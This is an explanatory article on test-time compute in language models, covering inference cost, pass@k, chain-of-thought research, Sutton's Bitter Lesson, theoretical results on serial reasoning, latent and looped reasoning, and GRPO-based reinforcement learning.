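# Test-time compute, serial reasoning traces and the bitter lesson

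## Language models, computation at answer time, and the bitter lesson

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Language models can generally solve harder problems with more test-time compute. They usually use it to write out their working before the final answer, in a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) that may be thousands of words long. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI made the method widely known with its o1 model in September 2024.

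In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computation outlast methods built on human knowledge. Reasoning models fit this thesis awkwardly. They exploit computation, but they start from a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually follow a single line of steps, whereas a chess program compares millions of positions.

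### What one answer costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used about 23 billion tokens of web pages, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models. The result of this stage is a pretrained language model. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers questions.

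To write each token of an answer, the model makes a forward pass, which runs the text so far, in numerical form, through the network's layers in order and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Every pass goes through the same layers, whether the next token is a comma or the result of a hard multiplication. An ordinary language model therefore computes for longer by writing more tokens, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

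Nearly all the computation in a pass is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, or about 2×10¹⁵ for a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens. A ten-token answer without a trace would need a thousandth of that.

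The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues give the full number of operations per token as 2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens in the context) × (width), where the width is the number of values the network uses to represent a token. In their standard design N is about 12 × (layers) × (width)², so attention needs as many operations as the 2N term only when the number of tokens in the context reaches twelve times the width. For a 100-billion-parameter model with a width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens. Attention adds only about 8% at 10,000 tokens, but at a million it would take eight times as many operations as everything else. This is why DeepSeek-AI redesigned attention for its latest models. With a million tokens in context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor.

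For many current models, N should count only the parameters active for each token. These models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many small sub-networks and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so it performs about 10¹¹ operations per token, 3% of what the full count would imply.

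Training takes more computation per token, about 6N operations, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 10²⁵ operations, while an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵. Leaving attention aside, pretraining took as much computation as about ten billion long answers. The developer does it only once, but every question requires new computation to answer.

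### One long trace, many attempts, or search

Given a million tokens to answer one question, a model could write a single trace of a million tokens or a hundred separate traces of 10,000. By the 2N rule, both use the same amount of compute (attention makes the single trace use more), but they are different computations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes everything a model might write as a tree that forks at each choice of token and has a finished answer at the end of every branch. Methods of using test-time compute differ in how they move through this tree.

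Serial scaling puts all the compute into extending one candidate answer, so there is little to coordinate. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines it by the dependence of later computations on earlier ones. If the model starts with a misconception, there is no parallel attempt that might avoid it, so the model has to notice and correct the mistake within the same text. Adding machines also does little to shorten the wait, because step 5,000 cannot start until step 4,999 has finished.

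Parallel sampling produces many complete attempts independently, then chooses among them. It may pick the most common answer or use a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. The attempts can run at the same time on separate machines, but none can use what another has found. An imperfect verifier also has more chances to accept a wrong answer as the number of attempts grows.

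Search evaluates unfinished attempts to decide which to continue and which to drop. It needs something like a value function, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed. Search wastes less effort than blind sampling when these estimates are good. But bad estimates can make it drop every path to the correct answer, and Hariri and colleagues point out that no later computation will then recover it. Practical systems often mix these methods, for example by drawing many long traces and taking a vote.

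### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers measure the potential of parallel sampling with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries (p = 1%) has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of solving it at least once in k = 100 attempts. Ten attempts would give just under 10%, and 300 about 95%. For small p, the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success grows as 1/p, so a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries takes 10,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, in which each further problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy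 ones are solved.

The formula applies to a single problem, and p varies widely between problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. If p were 28.8% for every problem, 100 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. The success rates on three sample problems were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, and 100 attempts at the hardest of these give a 39% chance of solving it.

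Putting a measured success rate into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as the success rate rises. Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts per problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

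Pass@k is an upper limit on practical performance, because it assumes a perfect way to pick out the correct attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from a hundred attempts. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token instead solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from sampling was lost.

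Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split final accuracy into the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the system submits one if it does. They had each of five inexpensive reasoning models write three programs for each of 100 problems. When the same model read its three programs and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most examples supplied with the problem raised that to 453. Much of the gap arose because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

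### From prompting to o1

The idea of letting a model write intermediate steps is older than reasoning models. A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), traces it to "scratchpads", which Nye and colleagues used mainly on programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), then showed that a large model needed no extra training to do this. The researchers put eight examples with each step written out into the prompt, and the model imitated the pattern on new questions. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Most models under 10 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they had without them. When a 137-billion-parameter model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored 6.4%,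 against 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with real ones, so in that model the content of the steps mattered and additional tokens alone did not help.

By 2024 researchers were asking how much a fixed model could improve with more computation at answer time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from software projects. The share of problems with at least one correct fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that a model given extra test-time compute could outperform one 14 times larger, though only on problems that the smaller model already solved some of the time.

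With o1, OpenAI also changed the training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and reports that accuracy rose smoothly with both more of this training and more time spent thinking. The plots have a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The AIME scores do not show how much of the jump from 12% to 74% came from the new training and how much from longer traces.

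### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay dated 13 March 2019, Sutton argues from history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the cost of computation falls exponentially. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can add little except their own knowledge of the domain. This helps within a typical project, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform best.

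His first case is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, in programs that also learned a value function by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning has since moved the field further in that direction. Early computer vision used hand-designed notions such as edges and "generalized cylinders", but neural networks with far less built in have replaced them.

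Sutton draws four observations from this record:

1. Researchers have repeatedly put what they know about a domain into the systems they build.
2. The approach brings early gains every time, and the people who use it enjoy it.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation by search and learning.

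Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" as computation grows. He is right to say "seem", because he offers four histories and no measurements, and he concedes that some built-in structure survived in computer vision. The winning networks there still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

The essay's second lesson bears more directly on language models. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and build in only methods that let a system find such things for itself. He wants agents that can "discover like we can" rather than contain what people have already discovered.

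The essay gives reasons both for and against treating pretrained language models as an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton praises speech systems for learning from huge training sets, and next-token prediction on trillions of tokens is the same kind of method on a larger scale. But a network trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, and Sutton later expressed scepticism about language models.

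### What is in dispute

*o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, interprets o1 as running no explicit search algorithm. On this reading, reinforcement learning has made o1 better at implicit search within its chain of thought, so the bitter lesson now extends to test time. All three claims are contested.

Reasoning traces might let a model solve problems that it could not otherwise solve at all, or they might only make it reliable on problems that it already solved once in a hundred tries. The second possibility is why pass@k often comes up in the debate over whether reasoning traces raise capability.

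OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one was failing, which looks much like backtracking in a search. This similarity does not show whether reasoning traces also scale as search does. The property Sutton had in mind is that accuracy keeps rising at compute budgets far beyond those used in training.

A pretrained language model may still be the core of the system, with training drawing the reasoning out of it. DeepSeek-AI reports that its smaller model, with 13 billion active parameters, gets results comparable to the larger one's on reasoning tasks if it has a larger thinking budget. It still trails on tests of knowledge, which the company attributes to its smaller size. Extra reasoning steps can apparently make up for a smaller network in some tasks, but both models had already been trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

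## What extra serial steps let a model compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer applies attention and then a small network to every token. Designers set the number of layers in advance, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. This number limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it outputs a token.

For every token, the model holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. A layer can use the hidden states of earlier tokens, but only as the layer below output them. Only layers 11 and above can use a result that first appears in layer 10. If each step depends on the result of the previous one and needs at least one layer, a 60-layer model can take at most 60 such steps between reading a question and choosing the first word of its answer. A longer question gives the model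 more tokens to process in parallel, but doesn't raise this limit.

Writing a token lifts this limit. The model produces the token after its last layer and feeds it into the first layer of the next pass, so that pass can use a result that took all 60 layers to compute. Ten tokens allow up to 600 layers of dependent computation, and 10,000 tokens allow up to 600,000.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

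Suppose a model is given a row of five objects and a list of pairs of positions to swap, in order. It must work out which object ends up in the third position.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| swap positions 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| swap positions 1 and 5 | E D C A B |
| swap positions 3 and 4 | E D A C B |
| swap positions 2 and 3 | E A D C B |

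The answer is D. Each row depends only on the row above and one instruction, so even a shallow network can write the next row. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 rows, or 5,000 tokens if each object takes one token.

A 60-layer model that has to answer immediately cannot go through 1,000 swaps one by one, but it could merge them. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so the network could combine the 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, those into 250, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long to handle this way. Training would also have to find the merging method.

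Adding up 1,000 numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 is much easier to do in parallel than a series of swaps. Unlike the order of the swaps, the order of the numbers makes no difference, so the network only has to count how often each one occurs.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to work out the combined result of successive rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the order after each rearrangement solved the task if they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

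A third set of models had to predict the intermediate orders during training but could not read them back as input. They received the same information about the method as the models that wrote traces, but still did poorly on this task. This is good evidence that the benefit came from feeding results back, and that the extra instruction in the training data was not enough.

### What the theorems establish

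The formal results compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs the value that most of its inputs have. Earlier work showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that tracking five objects and finding out whether a route connects two points in a network are both outside this class. The results below depend on conjectures of this kind.

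Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering, for an input of length n:

- If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of n, the gain is slight at most. The transformer still cannot solve problems that need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, and the authors found no concrete problem on which such short traces would help.
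- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The swap task is such a machine with 120 states, one for each order of five objects.
- If it grows polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P).

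In the proof, each written token stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly generalised normalisation step, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Their upper limits on what a trace can add hold without the first two assumptions. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

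Li and colleagues assume that every number in the network has a fixed number of digits, as it does in practice. This makes a transformer without a trace even weaker, because it cannot use MAJORITY gates and so cannot determine whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones. If it writes T tokens, however, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. To show this, they order the gates so that each comes after its inputs, and the model writes one gate's output per token. At each step, attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer combines them. The network's parameters encode the circuit's wiring, so the theorem allows a different network for every input length.

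Their argument also explains why very short traces add so little. A trace of T binary tokens has 2ᵀ possible contents. A shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one that matches what the model would have written. If T grows only logarithmically in n, then 2ᵀ is polynomial in n, and the circuit stays within the permitted size.

### One long trace against exponentially many short ones

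These theorems compare a trace with no trace. A model could also spend the same number of tokens on many short traces, and it is less obvious that this would be worse than one long trace. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied this choice using graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The model receives a randomly ordered list of edges between randomly numbered points, and has to determine which one of two target points is connected to a starting point. The graph consists of two separate, identical pieces, so a guess is right 50% of the time.

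Their first theorem covers the extreme case in which the short traces have constant length. A single trace of polynomial length solves the task, since the model can explore outwards from the start until it meets a target. A majority vote over polynomially many constant-length traces does barely better than chance on the hardest graphs. Each short trace stays within TC⁰ and the vote adds only one MAJORITY gate, so the whole ensemble is still a shallow circuit. Such circuits cannot solve connectivity if the usual conjecture holds. The result on voting applies only to constant-length traces, and it rules out a polynomial number of them without showing that the number needed is exponential.

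The exponential gap was obtained by replacing the transformer with an abstract explorer, which begins at the starting point and can look up the neighbours of one already discovered point at a time. It explores a "bridge graph", a chain of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one twice as long, and they look the same at the junction.

An explorer with just enough queries for the shortest path, l × d, has to guess right at every junction, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 2ᵈ, or about one in a million with 20 junctions. The theorem shows that with any budget up to a fixed fraction below 1.5 × l × d queries, the explorer's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a majority vote needs exponentially many runs to be right two times in three. With slightly more than 2 × l × d queries, a single run almost always succeeds. A trace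 a little over a third longer can therefore replace exponentially many shorter ones.

This theorem is about the explorer, which is an abstraction of a real model. A transformer, by contrast, sees the whole list of edges at once and can follow a few of them within its layers. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction has no direct theoretical backing, so the "exponentially" in the paper's title depends on whether real models behave like the explorer.

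Researchers trained small, four-layer transformers from scratch on bridge graphs with up to five junctions. Some models learned from traces that gave only the shortest path, and others from traces of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it ends and then goes back to try another. On the five-junction graphs, the depth-first models always produced a valid route. The shortest-path models scored 0.0%, and models trained on only the final route of the depth-first search, without its wrong turns, scored 11%.

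The shortest-path models succeeded as often as random guessing at each junction would, with probability 1 / (3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹) for d junctions. For five junctions, that is 1 in 768. By the pass@k formula, these models would need about 2,300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one valid path, whereas a single depth-first trace was enough.

Some of this gap comes from the training data. Data that contains only shortest paths has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and in the experiments, models trained on it could not continue properly after one. But trace length also mattered. When many traces were sampled from the depth-first model and cut off at various lengths, fewer and longer traces did better for any fixed total number of tokens.

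Models with fewer layers to process each token also needed smaller written steps. Two-layer models failed on the larger graphs when the trace listed each point only on the first visit, but succeeded when it also included every step back.

The team then tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They used 32 random numberings of a small bridge graph and made each model write 4,096 tokens by replacing any attempt to stop with the word "wait". They then cut the traces off at different points and asked for an answer. Accuracy stayed near chance for roughly the first thousand tokens, and voting over as many as 64 traces helped only after that point. These measurements agree with the theory, but they cover one small family of graphs, and part of the threshold arises because the models spent much of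 those first thousand tokens describing their approach.

Graph search also favours long traces more than most tasks do, because each step is easy, the method is known and a correct path is easy to recognise. Even on this task, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that longer traces brought diminishing returns, and that beyond a certain length additional samples were a better use of computation.

### Being able to express a method and learning it

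In an expressivity proof, the mathematician chooses the network's parameters, but in practice training has to find them from examples, and the theorems do not guarantee that it will. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show that a large model needs a trace for a list of 20 swaps. Extra steps also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve mathematically. A one-layer attention model learns to imitate gradient descent, which improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. The model trains on traces of K corrections each, and the researchers then let it make more than K. The architecture can express the exact correction, so any failure is due to learning.

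Whether the model learns the exact correction depends on two ratios. The first is the number of training problems times K − 1, divided by the number of unknowns per problem, where K is the number of corrections in each training trace. The second, α, is the number of examples per problem divided by the number of unknowns. If the first ratio exceeds both 1 and 1/α, the model learns the correction exactly and can continue correcting past the length of its training traces. With 96 unknowns, 60 examples per problem and two corrections per trace, this takes about 154 training problems.

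Below the threshold, the model learns an imperfect correction. Its error stays bounded, grows quadratically or grows exponentially with the number of steps, depending on the two quantities. When each problem comes with few examples, adding training traces can make long runs worse before it makes them better. Real language models are far more complicated, but the result shows how a model can be accurate over a few steps without having learned a procedure that stays accurate when repeated.

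### Dots in place of words

A trace gives the model both more forward passes and written intermediate results. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes alone would help by having the model write a row of dots instead of a trace, and found no benefit. Li and colleagues explain that a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

Each dot does, however, add a hidden state that passes through all the layers alongside the others, so the model can do more work in parallel, although the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task where this extra parallel work would be enough. They chose 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the addition ignores carries. The number of triples grows with the cube of the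 list's length, but a network can check pairs in parallel, using one dot for each pair, and then look for a third item that brings a pair's sum to zero.

With dots, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters scored 100% on lists of 12 items. Without them, it scored 66%, which is close to chance. The model remained within TC⁰ even with the dots, because adding up to a polynomial number of them does not change the number of layers.

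Models trained only on sequences with dots did no better than models without dots. Models learned to use the dots when half their training data consisted of written traces that split the problem into independent parts. When the traces were serial, with later steps depending on earlier results, what the models learned from them did not carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning in text is serial, so Pfau and colleagues thought it unlikely that the language models of the time would benefit from dots.

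Larger models have since begun to benefit without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active) and Kimi K2 (a trillion, 32 billion active) with dots or counting sequences placed between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations in which each variable depends on another, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's rose from 54% to 72%. The paper also cites earlier tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. But Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, improved by only four points on one task and not at all on addition.

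The researchers could see some of the work in the model's hidden states. When a question required adding two facts, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the researchers copied the hidden states at the dots from one question into another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the model was using what it had stored there.

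When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. For the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more tokens. Both findings fit the theory that dots add parallel computation within a single pass, while only written results add serial steps.

Using dots does not change the pretrained model's parameters, but the model can no longer use words to break a problem into steps, as examples in its training text do.

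### Thoughts that stay in the network

A model can also feed a result back without turning it into a word. In this form of latent reasoning, the extra serial computation happens in the network's internal numbers. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) sorts latent reasoning methods by where the computation happens. "Horizontal" methods produce hidden thoughts one after another, "parallel" methods refine a set of them together, and "vertical" methods do more computation within the hidden states of each ordinary token.

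Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, is the best-known horizontal method. After a forward pass, it uses the final hidden state as the next input in place of a token. After a set number of these passes, the model returns to writing text. Each hidden thought passes through every layer before becoming the next input, so ten of them allow as many dependent steps as ten written tokens. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes training Coconut in stages, with hidden thoughts gradually replacing segments of a written trace. A related method, CODI, trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into hidden thoughts.

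The main argument for passing hidden states forward instead of words is capacity. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats written reasoning as lossy compression for this reason. But capacity is only an upper limit, and a model has to learn to use it. Rounding each thought to a word may also help, since it removes small numerical errors that a hidden state would pass on.

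Training a model to reason in hidden thoughts is also harder, because it has to compute each thought before it can compute the next. The tokens of a written trace are all known in advance, so the model can learn from all of them at once.

*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the stronger recent results. Its method trains a model to sample hidden reasoning paths of varying length, favoring those that give good answers with little computation. In the paper's experiments, the method beat written traces. It also improved accuracy by an average of 9.5% and shortened the reasoning by 27.2% compared with strong earlier latent methods. These were fine-tuning and transfer experiments, so they do not show how hidden thoughts would compare with the very long written traces of the leading reasoning models.

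Coconut and CODI keep the pretrained model's knowledge, but they have to retrain the model to accept inputs unlike any token it has seen. They also need written reasoning to learn from. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) describes a method that makes each hidden thought a blend of ordinary token representations, so that people can read the steps back as words, which they cannot do when training leaves the thoughts unconstrained.

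### Running the same layers again

Looped language models are a vertical method because they add depth inside each token, running the same block of layers several times before outputting it. From a hidden state h₀, the block F computes h₁ = F(h₀), then h₂ = F(h₁), and so on with the same parameters each time. According to *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the looped model Huginn repeats a block of four layers and is trained with varying numbers of repetitions so that users can choose the depth later. Huginn also receives the original input again on every round, whereas Ouro, another looped model, only passes its hidden state along. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 3.5 billion parameters for the looped models that research groups have released.

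Looping a model's layers seems to help its reasoning more than its knowledge. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared an ordinary 24-layer model with a 12-layer model that ran its layers twice, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3% on math word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary model, but it was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next token, was 7.90 against 7.40. One would expect this result if a model needs parameters to store facts but mostly needs steps to reason.

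*Closing the Loop* (2026) measures how much computation the extra steps are worth by comparing a looped model with two ordinary models trained on the same data. The smaller ordinary model has as many parameters as the looped model, and the larger one uses as much computation per token as the looped model does in three loops. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
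| Ordinary, 1.4 billion parameters | 69.1% | 54.1% |
| Looped, 1 round | 60.7% | 44.2% |
| Looped, 2 rounds | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| Looped, 3 rounds | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Looped, 4 rounds | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary, 3.9 billion parameters | 82.8% | 64.5% |

With three rounds, the looped model far outperformed the ordinary model of its own size. But the larger ordinary model, using the same computation, matched or beat it on every benchmark, so looping saved memory here but not computation. The fourth round added almost nothing on MATH.

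A few loops also provide much less depth than a trace does. Four rounds turn 24 layers into 96, while an unlooped 24-layer model that writes 100 tokens can use 2,400 layers in sequence. A fixed number of rounds raises the theoretical limit on a single token but doesn't remove it, whereas letting the number of rounds grow with the problem does. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of a written trace in m rounds, but Le and colleagues point out that the construction also needs m extra token positions and a wider network. LOTUS, the method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), supplies such positions by adding a block of hidden slots that the looped model refines in parallel.

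This may be why the stronger looped models, such as Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, still write traces. Le and colleagues report that its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 71.6% to 86.0% when reinforcement learning rewarded its predictions on every round of the loop instead of only the last. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens in both cases.

Developers can train a looped model from scratch or build one from a pretrained model. Huginn learned language from scratch, with its loops in place. Bae and colleagues instead converted a pretrained Gemma model into a block that runs twice, with small corrections for each round, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In the best balanced version, average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 46.0% after the first round and 52.6% after the second. Looping can also work without language pretraining, as in small recursive networks that learn puzzles.

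Looped models have recently moved beyond research prototypes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open model, small enough for a laptop, that runs its middle layers three times per token. The company says this lets the model reach answers in fewer tokens. The model scored 48.2% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software tasks, which was the best result for any open model with under 100 billion parameters. Competing models differ from it in many other ways, so the score does not show how much the loops helped.

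The largest model said to use the technique is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that Astra has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses looping as a possible explanation but treats the details of the architecture as rumour. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from extra depth without a version of Astra that differs only in its architecture.

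## How models are trained to reason at length

Next-token prediction teaches a model to write like people, who rarely record their checks and false starts. A pretrained model can produce reasoning steps when prompted, but its training never rewarded it for reaching the right answer. Developers add that reward with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answers.

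### One round of training

RLVR repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes a group of separate traces for one question. They differ because software picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The algorithm computes each trace's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group.
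4. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and traces with a negative advantage less probable.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For trace i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

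Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct trace has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes are weighted more heavily.

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model solves some of the time.

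Raschka (2026) points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. The update still applies to the whole trace, because every token in it shares the same advantage. If a trace contains a mistake and later corrects it, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction. Useful habits are reinforced only because they appear more often in successful traces than in failed ones, and it takes many traces for that difference to show.

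GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be the probability of a trace under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × (distance from a reference model).

The "clip" function keeps ρ within the stated range, so making a good trace more than 1 + ε times as probable in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. DeepSeek-AI found that a tight limit stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a loose one could make training unstable. The last term penalizes differences between the model and an earlier copy of it. DeepSeek-AI gave this term a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the copy every 400 updates, so the model could still change a lot over the course of training.

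The older standard algorithm, PPO, also trains a value function, a second network that is usually about as large as the model itself. This network has to predict the final reward, which is especially hard for long traces because the model may later reject what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline instead. In a comparison on MATH in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was therefore mostly that it needed fewer computing resources and less tuning.

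### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI published its training method in January 2025, and the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. The paper's most informative experiment is R1-Zero, a model that learned to write long traces without fine-tuning on examples of them.

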